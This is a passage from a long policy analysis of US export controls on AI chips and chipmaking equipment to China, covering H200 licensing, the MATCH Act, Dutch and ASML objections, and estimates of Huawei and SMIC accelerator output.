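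Michael Horowitz, another speaker at the briefing, said that China's military is trying to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027 and regards AI as important to that goal. Imported chips are useful as soon as they are installed, so an H200 delivered in 2026 could contribute. The benefits that Huang and ITIF describe, such as Nvidia's market share and developers' loyalty to its software, would come over many years. People who expect the most dangerous period to come soon therefore have reason to withhold chips, even if sales would hurt Huawei in the 2030s, while those who expect a long commercial contest have reason to sell.

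Huang also told Patel that China's military already has all the compute it needs for the uses that worry Americans. ChinaTalk doubts that the military's needs have such a limit, and Patel argued that a million AI hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand. Huang's argument is stronger if the military needs only a small share of China's chips, because the government can give its armed forces first claim on them, and a national shortage might then fall mainly on commercial users.

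Another objection is that the chips would otherwise go to Americans. Rush Doshi raised this at the briefing, and CSIS's *Export Controls* records the same concern among analysts. If American buyers would take every chip Nvidia makes, selling some to China adds little to its income, which weakens the argument that Chinese revenue pays for American research. The January rule tries to protect American buyers by making exporters certify that a sale will not delay American orders, but Nvidia would be certifying its own supply.

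Jessica Brandt, also at the briefing, suggested renting China computing power instead of selling it chips. The supplier could cut off access at any time, which would address the complaint that chips already sold keep working. A customer would also find it harder to divert the computing undetected, and every renewal would give Washington another chance to negotiate. In November 2026 the administration instead restricted large-scale renting abroad and left its policy on H200 sales in place.

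### Who the approved buyers are

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by the Republican Brian Mast, released the Commerce Department's licensing data. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, reported that Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China. The department had approved nearly 880,000 by May, including 272,000 for four well-known companies. The figures for Baidu and BYD, and for all other buyers, come from subtraction:

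| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Listed since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | Added briefly in February 2026, then again in June |
| Baidu and BYD together | 47,000 | 47,000 | Added briefly in February 2026, then again in June |
| All others | about 2.25 million | about 608,000 | Not stated |

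Only Tencent was formally on the Pentagon's list when the department approved the sales. The data do not show which models the four companies applied for. Most of the public criticism has concerned these companies, but more than two-thirds of the approved chips were for other buyers. Reuters had reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent received approval for more than 400,000 H200s. If both sets of figures are right, ByteDance accounts for at least 175,000, leaving more than 400,000 for less familiar companies.

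One of those names is New Matrix. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation. Reporters visited the company's address in an industrial park northwest of Beijing and found an empty building, and the property managers had no record of the firm. Corporate records connect New Matrix's owners to a private equity firm that Washington put on a restricted list in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front. The Times found that the department had cleared dozens of questionable companies to buy or handle the chips.

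Nvidia replied that the review took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The department rejected or left undecided about three-quarters of what the companies requested, and Nvidia's sales of H200s to China in the quarter to October were only about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The evidence against New Matrix shows poor vetting but does not show that any of its chips reached the military. Still, if officials can approve a company with no visible office, they are unlikely to know who is using its servers a year later. Better vetting would do little about the large cloud companies, which are easy to identify but rent computing power to many customers.

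The data caused more trouble for the administration because of when they came out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that The New York Times had reported in October on Jensen Huang's close relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to the Times, US intelligence officials had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied for him. Jensen Huang told members of Congress that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee about the approvals.

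### Chips without tighter tool controls

Some critics could accept a version of the partial bargain but say the administration has carried out only the half that suits Nvidia. In its notes on the Patel interview, ChinaTalk complained of "zero movement on the tooling side", despite the AI Action Plan's promise of controls on parts for chipmaking machines. It allowed one exception, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to firms they mostly owned. Washington shelved that rule after China tightened its controls on rare earths. The complaint is slightly overstated, since in the same month as the rule the government ended the standing permission for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. But neither step closed the gaps that Ball and McGuire described to Congress.

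McGuire described those gaps more specifically in his testimony. American companies may not sell any equipment to an advanced Chinese factory, even tools for older chips, and their technicians may not work there. Dutch and Japanese companies face much looser limits, and their staff were still working inside SMIC and Huawei plants. He thought China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's help. He also wanted Washington to stop exempting Dutch and Japanese shipments from the foreign direct product rule.

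The administration can reply that the existing tool controls remain in force, and that a partial bargain requires Washington only to keep them. That would satisfy a narrow definition of the bargain, but not Thompson or Ball, who both wanted the loopholes closed. If Washington sells chips while leaving the loopholes open, China can import compute and expand its own chip production at the same time.

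Doshi also complained that Washington got nothing from China in return. He told the briefing that the administration released both the H20 and the H200 after lobbying at home, without any request from China. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's claim that the H20 decision was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. No official has pointed to a Chinese concession for the H200.

### The MATCH Act

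In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to add the missing tool controls, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Moolenaar is a co-sponsor. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) quotes McGuire calling the bill "critical to protecting U.S. and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking".

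Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main kinds of restriction in the bill. The first applies to the whole of China and covers immersion DUV scanners, which print finer lines by using a film of water between the lens and the wafer. SMIC uses them for its 7-nanometre chips. An earlier version of the bill also banned certain etching tools throughout the country, but an amendment dropped that ban. The second applies to five companies and all their subsidiaries and affiliates: SMIC, Huawei, ChangXin Memory Technologies, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the flash-memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. Officials would by default refuse licences to supply them with equipment, spare parts and technical support.

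Both kinds of restriction respond to ways Chinese companies have worked around the present rules. Ball had described factories moving scanners bought for older chips to advanced lines, and AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* recommends controlling a scanner by what it can print, whatever the buyer says it is for. Listed companies can also buy through newer companies that Washington has not yet listed. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, says Lam Research may have moved some sales in 2023 and 2024 from restricted firms to substitutes that could still buy American tools. The bill would cover any new SMIC subsidiary from the day it was founded.

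The MATCH Act would give US agencies 60 days from becoming law to identify the equipment and factories it covers. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and up to 90 more if they were making progress. After that, Washington would impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, companies that disobeyed could face fines, seizure of assets or the loss of American parts. The bill would also write the existing tool controls into law, so that no president could trade them away without Congress.

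An early version of the bill would have stopped ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that lawmakers have softened this, and the companies would now need American permission. The change will make little difference if officials rarely grant permission. How long the machines would run without servicing is disputed.

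As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to its inclusion in the annual defence bill, and Eastland's sources said his was the last approval it needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it has not yet published the final text of this one or voted on it. The White House and Nvidia got a chip measure called the Gain AI Act removed from the 2025 version, but this time the bills were still in place after the stage at which administrations usually seek changes. Democrats also won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections, starting in January, and many of them want tougher oversight of Nvidia.

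The defence bill is also due to include two measures on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, summed them up as sending China neither chips nor the equipment to make them. The package Eastland describes is less strict, because it would ban chips a generation ahead of the H200 but apparently leave the H200 itself to case-by-case review. Combined with the MATCH Act, that would be close to a partial bargain with the tool controls Thompson wanted. McGuire would get most of what he wants on tools but not an end to H200 sales.

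### What ASML and the Dutch government object to

The Dutch government already restricts EUV scanners and the better DUV ones, so it accepts that some machines should not go to China. Its main objection to the MATCH Act is that Washington would be making the rules for a Dutch company. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government considers this unacceptable between partners. The Foreign Ministry argues that each state is responsible for its own security policy and export controls (UA.News, *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the United States "is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML is headquartered. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

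The economic argument is that a broad ban would hurt Western companies more than China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of Applied Materials' and Tokyo Electron's, according to an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times. Some of that money pays for the research that keeps these companies ahead of Chinese competitors. Without it, they would have to cut research, find other customers or accept lower profits.

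Supporters of the ban can point to the House Select Committee's finding that at four of the five big toolmakers, 45 per cent of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from companies now under restrictions. So the sales that fund Western research have also equipped the factories that worry Washington. China's share of ASML's equipment sales was only about 15 per cent in 2022, before a buying spree raised it to 40 per cent in 2024. ASML was already the only maker of EUV scanners before that spree, so it did not need the extra Chinese orders to gain its lead, though losing a fifth of its revenue now would still seriously hurt the company.

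The Economist also argues that the bill would help Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers who can no longer buy from abroad. It cites estimates by the broker Bernstein that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that tighter limits could speed up rival technology in China. A lithography expert who writes under a pseudonym told The Economist that if ASML had to stop servicing its scanners, the Chinese company Shanghai Aishengna would probably take over the work. It could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. Requiring permission for servicing instead of banning it reduces this danger if officials grant that permission.

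The main reply, from CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, is that China has made its greatest progress in industries without export controls. It draws on a 2024 Bernstein study of the goals China set in 2015, which found that China was likely to beat its targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for chipmaking equipment and materials. CSIS concludes that the difficulty of each industry predicts China's progress better than foreign controls do. This is good evidence that China would have tried to replace foreign tools anyway. It is weaker evidence of how much the controls have sped up the attempt, because chipmaking equipment may be harder to master than chip design. The increase in Chinese toolmakers' share since 2021 doesn't show this either, because Beijing was already subsidising them.

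The ban would also affect chips unrelated to AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and The Economist says China could not expand that production without new DUV scanners. Supplies of these chips and of older kinds of memory would tighten, just as buyers are hoping that new Chinese factories will bring down high prices. McGuire would see slower growth in this part of China's industry as a benefit, because he fears that China could use control of ordinary chips to disrupt other countries' supply chains. Both sides expect the ban to hold back Chinese production of ordinary chips, but they disagree about whether less dependence on China would justify more expensive chips.

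China could also retaliate. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* argues that American controls on advanced computing became so broad that Beijing answered with broad controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, which many industries use. ChinaTalk expects a law to provoke less retaliation than an executive order, because the president could tell Xi that he had no control over it. That may be optimistic, since the Chinese government condemned the MATCH Act while it was still a bill. In July, after lawmakers moved to put the three bills into the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

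Few of these critics want to loosen both kinds of control. The Dutch objection is about who decides what ASML may sell, and would be the same whatever Washington did about Nvidia. ASML's warnings are about tools. ITIF favours selling chips, and wants Washington to use trade talks to keep the Chinese market open to American chipmakers. The Economist opposes the MATCH Act but argued in a July 2025 editorial that America was easing its chip controls at exactly the wrong time, so its position is nearly the reverse of the partial bargain. Beijing objects most consistently to both kinds of control.

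### Whose business each control helps

Many of these positions match the commercial interests of the people who hold them. Miller (2025), in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*, an opinion article for The Washington Post, explained why. Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, observed that limits on tools hurt toolmakers but help chip producers by slowing their Chinese competitors. Limits on chips hurt companies such as Nvidia but help American cloud companies, whose Chinese rivals then have less computing to sell. Extending his reasoning to the rest of the industry gives roughly this picture:

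| Companies outside China | Effect of controls on tools | Effect of controls on accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers, such as ASML and Applied Materials | They lose Chinese customers | Little direct effect |
| Chip factories and memory makers, such as TSMC and Micron | Chinese competitors grow more slowly | They lose some orders unless other customers take the capacity |
| Chip designers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Huawei can make fewer chips | They lose Chinese customers |
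| Cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Chinese competitors have fewer chips | Chinese competitors have fewer chips, and more are left for them to buy |

The table simplifies some of this. Samsung and SK Hynix have factories in China, so tool controls hurt them as well as their competitors. American toolmakers also have mixed feelings about the MATCH Act, which would take away some of their Chinese sales but would also stop Dutch and Japanese companies from making sales that American companies can't. The House Select Committee found that foreign toolmakers' revenue from restricted Chinese companies grew substantially as Washington tightened the rules on American toolmakers.

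Cloud companies have moved from opposing limits on AI chip exports to supporting them. Microsoft and other big technology firms opposed the Biden administration's plan to limit AI chip exports to more than 150 countries. By late 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were supporting the Gain AI Act, which would have let Congress block sales of high-end chips to China. Miller attributes this change to years of chip shortages and the prospect of competing abroad with Chinese clouds running American chips. Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, similarly reports that executives at leading AI companies expected H200s to turn Alibaba and others into new competitors around the world.

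Trump has pointed to the 25 per cent fee, but Miller notes that technology companies often earn higher margins than that by selling AI services over the cloud. A Chinese company that runs its own models on H200s and rents them out abroad could take that business from Americans. Supporters of the chip sales argue that they spread American technology. McGuire told the briefing that he too wants the world to use American technology, but that this should mean American chips in American clouds running American models. By that standard, selling H200s to Alibaba helps American chipmakers at the expense of American cloud and model companies.

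ChinaTalk goes further and says that only Nvidia and AMD gain from exporting chips to China, and that among Western companies only the toolmakers gain from exporting tools. ChinaTalk was surprised that more of the industry did not publicly support limits on chip sales, and suspected that companies feared losing their place in the queue for Nvidia's chips. Huang told Patel that Nvidia does not allocate chips that way.

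Nvidia has less to lose from chip controls than it did a year ago. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that on 30 November the company signalled it was open to supporting limits on exports to American adversaries. Three days later Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies, and Senator Jim Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill to give those companies priority. The MATCH Act would not directly restrict anything Nvidia sells.

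## How far tool controls limit China's chip output

Supporters and opponents of H200 sales both assume that China cannot make enough accelerators for itself. The tool controls are meant to preserve that shortage. Without EUV scanners, SMIC is limited to a 7-nanometre-class process and multiple patterning, so it makes fewer and weaker accelerators than it otherwise could.

The effect of tool controls is hard to measure, partly because Washington has also cut Huawei off from TSMC and from imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Those measures would cause some of China's chip shortage even if SMIC could buy any machine it wanted.

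### From wafers to accelerators

A chip factory prints many copies of a processor on each wafer, cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies, and throws away the ones that don't work. Huawei's Ascend 910C puts two dies in one package. Some packages fail in assembly, and the rest need HBM before Huawei can sell them as accelerators. So the arithmetic has two steps:

packaged processors = W × D × Y × P / n

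accelerators = packaged processors or M, whichever is smaller

W is the number of wafers the factory starts in a year, D the number of dies on each, Y the yield, P the share of packages that survive assembly and n the number of dies in a package. M is the number of accelerators the company has enough HBM to build.

D is a matter of geometry. For a wafer 300 millimetres across and a die with an area of A square millimetres,

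D ≈ π × 300² / (4A) − π × 300 / √(2A)

where the second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. An assumed area of 650 square millimetres, which is large but normal for an AI processor, gives about 83 dies. McGuire's wafer estimates in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview about Huawei and Nvidia, imply about 80.

Industry insiders put the yield at about 40 per cent when a factory makes advanced chips with older lithography, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to the Economist article in Hindustan Times. The example below applies both yields to the same number of wafers.

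| | At 40% yield | At 80% yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started in a year | 48,000 | 48,000 | Assumed: 4,000 a month |
| Dies printed | 3.84 million | 3.84 million | Assumed: 80 per wafer |
| Working dies | 1.54 million | 3.07 million | Reported yields |
| Packaged processors | 576,000 | 1,152,000 | Two dies each, as in the 910C; assumed: 75% survive assembly |
| Finished accelerators | 300,000 | 300,000 | Assumed: enough HBM for 300,000 |

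Doubling the yield adds no accelerators, because there is no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the extra processors. With unlimited HBM, the factory at 40 per cent yield could nearly double its output without buying another scanner. With enough HBM for only 300,000 accelerators, the yield could fall to about 21 per cent without reducing output.

The 40 per cent figure is shaky because the insiders' estimate comes without a die size, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model of random defects, yield falls exponentially with area. So if 40 per cent described an assumed 100-square-millimetre phone chip, a 650-square-millimetre AI die from the same factory would yield less than 1 per cent, though designers can do better than that by building in spare circuits. If it instead described the AI die, the phone chip would yield about 87 per cent.

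McGuire told ChinaTalk that a 30 per cent yield with 75 per cent of packages surviving would be generous to Huawei, and that a 10 per cent yield with 50 per cent surviving was possible. With the same 48,000 wafers, the first pair of figures gives 432,000 processors and the second gives 96,000. Estimates of SMIC's processor output can therefore differ more than fourfold even if they assume the same number of wafers.

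### Counting the Ascends of 2025

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would make about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, while the US government estimated 200,000. But McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports a SemiAnalysis estimate of up to 1.5 million dies and only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

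These accounts may describe different stages of the same production. At two dies each, 1.5 million dies would make 750,000 processors, which is close to 800,000. If the accounts do describe different stages, the higher figure is roughly what Huawei could have made with enough memory, and the lower one is what it could finish. The US government's estimate would then be at the bottom of SemiAnalysis's range for finished chips. According to McGuire, people familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000.

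Huawei got many of the dies from TSMC rather than SMIC, through two intermediaries, Sophgo and PowerAir. Rhodium Group says that estimates of 700,000 or more include them. McGuire puts the TSMC total at nearly 3 million dies, made in 2023 and 2024. That would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, several times the official estimate for 2025. Huawei had used some of those dies by then, and the older 910B needs only one, but Huawei could in principle have met the official estimate without any dies from SMIC.

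SemiAnalysis's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) put TSMC's share low, at thousands of wafers against tens of thousands from SMIC. McGuire's later figure of 3 million dies makes the TSMC estimate hard to accept, since at 80 dies per wafer that many would take 37,500 wafers even if every die worked.

An accelerator finished in Shenzhen with Taiwanese dies adds to China's compute, but it doesn't show how much the tool controls limit what SMIC can make with its scanners. McGuire, who favours strict controls, suspects that TSMC made most or even all of the dies in the 910B and 910C, though he has not proved it. If he is right, the controls were limiting SMIC far more than Huawei's sales suggested.

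Even the highest estimate falls well short of demand. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, which have about as much processing power on paper as 2.6 million 910Cs. If Huawei had made 800,000 910Cs, it could have met about 30 per cent of that demand.

### Output in 2026

The figures for 2026 should reveal more about SMIC, because it makes the Ascend 950PR, which is now Huawei's main product. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in May that Huawei aimed to produce about 750,000 of them this year, mostly in the second half, and still expected to fall short of demand. Huawei forecast AI chip revenue of $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At this year's prices, 750,000 cards would bring in roughly $7 billion to $9 billion, and the rest of the $12 billion would come from other chips and complete systems. The target and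 the forecast are compatible, but both come from Huawei and neither measures how many chips were delivered.

According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 a month by 2030. That implies a starting point of about 20,000 a month. SMIC's capacity for all chips at 22 nanometres and below may reach 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month this year, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. Huawei is also adding two factories.

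Huawei's target of 750,000 processors a year looks modest if SMIC can make 20,000 advanced wafers a month. At 80 dies a wafer, a 40 per cent yield and 75 per cent surviving assembly, the target would take about 2,600 wafers a month with one die per processor, or 5,200 with two. Phone processors use some of the remaining wafers, and Huawei makes more than 50 million of them a year, according to ChinaTalk. But the yield may be much lower than 40 per cent. On McGuire's low figures, even single-die processors would take about 15,600 wafers a month, most of SMIC's advanced output.

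The other likely constraint is memory. Reuters reported in September that Huawei and its competitors had raised prices because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) prices the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's next model, at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20 to 50 per cent in two months. *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology outlet CNews, reports that the 910C now costs more than 110,000 yuan, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year, and the 950PR more than 80,000, up from 60,000.

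Export controls cannot explain all of this, because memory has become scarce and expensive everywhere, but they probably explain why Chinese firms pay more than others. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* reports that Chinese chipmakers have bought HBM on the grey market since Washington restricted it in December 2024, often for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Those purchases also mean some restricted HBM is still reaching China.

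### The H200 against Huawei's chips

The sixfold lead that McGuire claimed for the H200 at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing is over Nvidia's own H20, not Huawei's best chip. In his written analysis, he gives the H200 more than six times the processing power of the H20, and the 910C about 80 per cent of the H200's. Phillips-Robins and Tan give a similar estimate: they put the H200 32 per cent ahead of the 910C, which means the 910C has about 76 per cent of its processing power.

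The gap is wider on real workloads. Researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, so the H100 was about 1.7 times as good. The H200 should do at least as well as the H100, because it is a similar chip with faster memory.

The 950PR has a lower rated performance than the 910C. Huawei rates it at 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations a second, according to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США* (2026). Multiplying that figure by the bit length, as US regulators do, gives a TPP of about 6,200, compared with 16,000 for the H200.

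| Chip compared with the H200 | H200's lead in processing power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | More than 6 times | Published specifications |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 1.3 times | Published specifications |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, in use | About 1.7 times | DeepSeek's comparison with the H100 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 2.6 times | Huawei's 4-bit figure, converted to TPP |

Huawei had reasons to make a chip like the 950PR. Unlike the 910C, it natively handles the low-precision numbers that make running a trained model cheaper. It is meant for reading a user's request, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does. But its memory, which Huawei says it designed itself, moves 1.4 terabytes a second, about a third of the H20's rate. A company with plenty of fast HBM would probably not have chosen this design for its main product.

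The 2026 target of 750,000 cards would provide about as much compute as 290,000 H200s. Beijing has reportedly allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to import more than 400,000 H200s, though far fewer have arrived. So Chinese output is still low enough for import decisions to change how much compute China has.

The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips should last for a while. Huawei's first chip to beat Nvidia's H200 will be the Ascend 960, which it plans to release in the last quarter of 2027. McGuire calculates that by then Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's, up from about five times in 2025. These forecasts rely on company roadmaps, and Huawei could move faster or slower than it plans.

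Huawei seems to be held back by manufacturing rather than design. In 2019 it designed the Ascend 910A, which on paper was better than Nvidia's leading chip of the time, and had TSMC make it. Then Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, and McGuire told ChinaTalk that Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024. The tool controls matter so much because Huawei has to use Chinese factories. If it could order from TSMC again, as Thompson proposed, SMIC's lack of EUV machines would hardly limit it.

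### Scanners already in China

China may already have enough scanners for a large increase in chip output. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) counts more than 300 ASML systems there. The Economist article in Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese factories, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Both figures are probably for immersion scanners, the kind SMIC needs for advanced chips. Another count, of about 1,400, probably includes older dry scanners and measuring equipment, which would make it a poor guide to how many accelerators China could make.

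A rough estimate of how many advanced wafers 340 scanners could handle assumes that each scanner makes 3,000 exposures a day and that each wafer needs 60 immersion exposures. At that rate, one scanner can handle 50 wafers a day, or 1,500 a month.

| Advanced wafers a month | Immersion scanners needed |
|---|---|
| 20,000 (about today's implied output) | 13 |
| 100,000 (SMIC's two-year goal) | 67 |
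| 500,000 (the 2030 goal) | 333 |

In practice SMIC would need more scanners, because they break down and only the better ones align layers accurately enough. Most of China's scanners are also used for memory and ordinary chips, but Beijing could move some of them to AI chips if it accepted shortages of the others. A ban on new scanners would therefore take years to limit accelerator production directly.

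Moving capacity between lines may be easy. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead wafer track. The US government had put only one of them on its restricted list, so the other could import machines for older chips. They also estimate that a network of factories tied to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, more than half of it American, making the network the world's fourth-largest buyer.

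None of this equipment gives SMIC a better process. In principle, multiple patterning can extend well beyond the 7-nanometre process. A single DUV exposure is limited to a half-pitch of 36 nanometres. Dividing the pattern in two reduces this to 18 nanometres, and dividing it in four reduces it to 9, about what an EUV scanner prints in one exposure. Killian (2026) notes in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* that SMIC has used DUV to print transistor gates closer together than those in Intel's 18A, a leading American process, though at far greater cost than with EUV.

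The extra steps raise the cost of making chips. If each additional exposure spoiled 2 per cent of the dies (an assumed figure), 34 additional exposures would halve the yield, for example from 80 per cent to 40. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told The Economist that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. SMIC's plan to expand 5-nanometre production suggests it is less pessimistic. Dai and SMIC could both be right if SMIC can make such chips in small numbers but not at a price or yield that would let Huawei fill large orders.

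### Chinese tools and Chinese memory

Local toolmakers' share of Chinese sales has grown to more than a quarter, by Bernstein's estimate, but it differs greatly between types of tool. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports strong sales of Chinese etching and deposition machines, but a lithography target of five machines a year, compared with about 130 from ASML. Patel and colleagues expected Shanghai-based AMEC to win orders for simpler kinds of etching regardless of what the US government did. At the time, no Chinese company could compete with Lam Research and Tokyo Electron in the very cold etching that advanced flash memory requires.

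The five machines are immersion DUV scanners from Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan. It has taken in engineering teams from two older lithography firms. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that factories were testing them. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, the company plans to make about 20 more in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies).

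Twenty-five scanners would add only about 7 per cent to China's stock, but if they were as good as ASML's, the calculation above suggests that they could handle all of SMIC's present advanced output. Their quality therefore matters more than their number. The person who described the project to Reuters said the machine was far from matching ASML's and needed more testing. According to All About Industries, a factory needs fast, reliable scanners that align one layer with the next across thousands of wafers. SMIC has been testing a related machine since September 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that it is designed for 28-nanometre chips and that multiple patterning might allow it to make 7-nanometre or even 5-nanometre ones.

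A Chinese immersion scanner would still depend on imports of the light-sensitive chemical coating used in chipmaking. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the type that immersion scanners need, according to Tom's Hardware.

Chinese EUV machines are much further off. Reports in December 2025 said that China had built a prototype, which Indian Defense News' *China Begins Production of Indigenous Immersion DUV Chipmaking Tools* (2026) described as years from production. The prototype had made no chips by August 2026, according to James.

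Since then, Chinese start-ups have announced progress on the light source, one part of such a machine. In October Langdao Silex exhibited one with a claimed output of 15 watts but did not switch it on. Early models of ASML's NXE:3400 scanner had sources of 125 to 150 watts, which were still too weak for large-scale production, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to measure its light where the hot tin plasma emits it, while ASML measures after mirrors have collected the light. Langdao expects to bring its source to market in three to five years, which means 2029 at the earliest.

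Most recently, EUVIC Optics raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million) in November 2026 from investors led by Singapore's Vertex Ventures. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian-language report, says the company has built a prototype light source. It intends to use solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide ones, and has chosen mirrors made of many small reflecting elements over a single large one. Its founder says the prototype can already help inspect chips and develop light-sensitive coatings. Neither company has a complete scanner, which also needs precise optics, moving stages and masks, all working together for months on end. China is unlikely to make accelerators in volume with its own EUV machines before 2030, and it could take much longer.

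China's memory supply may improve sooner. CNews reports that CXMT has tested HBM3, a generation behind the HBM3e in the H200, and planned to start producing it in 2026. Huawei says the two kinds of HBM in its Ascend 950 series are its own, but has not disclosed who makes them or where. If either source supplied enough memory, accelerator output could rise quickly, because China may already have more processors than it has memory for.

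CXMT needs chipmaking tools too, and has had relatively good access to them. The 2022 rules covered its most advanced memory process. A year later, US officials changed how they measured the process, which put CXMT outside the limit even though it had changed nothing, according to Patel and colleagues. They add that Applied Materials has earned more than $3 billion from CXMT. CXMT and the flash-memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies have also stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion, according to IO+. So the shortage of HBM, which probably limits Huawei most today, could end well before China has an EUV scanner.

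### If servicing stopped

Unlike a ban on new sales, ending maintenance would affect the machines already in China. IO+ reports that without ASML's technicians, yields at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months. Patel and colleagues expected advanced Chinese factories to be badly damaged or unable to operate within six months if every foreign toolmaker lost permission to supply or service them. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the estimates do not necessarily conflict, because IO+ considered ASML alone.

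China has already faced a partial cutoff of foreign chipmaking tools and servicing. SMIC lost its American technicians under the US rules, yet it began shipping chips from an improved 7-nanometre process in 2023 and is still producing. But this was a weak test of whether it could withstand a full cutoff, because Dutch and Japanese technicians stayed and American toolmakers found ways to keep selling. As of October 2024, for example, Lam Research could legally supply an advanced Chinese factory with an etching machine from its plant in Malaysia, as long as no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

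A lithography expert took the opposing view in The Economist, predicting that Aishengna would hire ASML's local staff and learn from the machines it took over. Chinese toolmakers already have some experience of learning from foreign machines. Patel and colleagues report that factories often install a Chinese machine beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that the Chinese maker can calibrate its own. Former ASML engineers could probably keep many scanners running, at least at first, but replacement lenses, lasers and software would be much harder to find.

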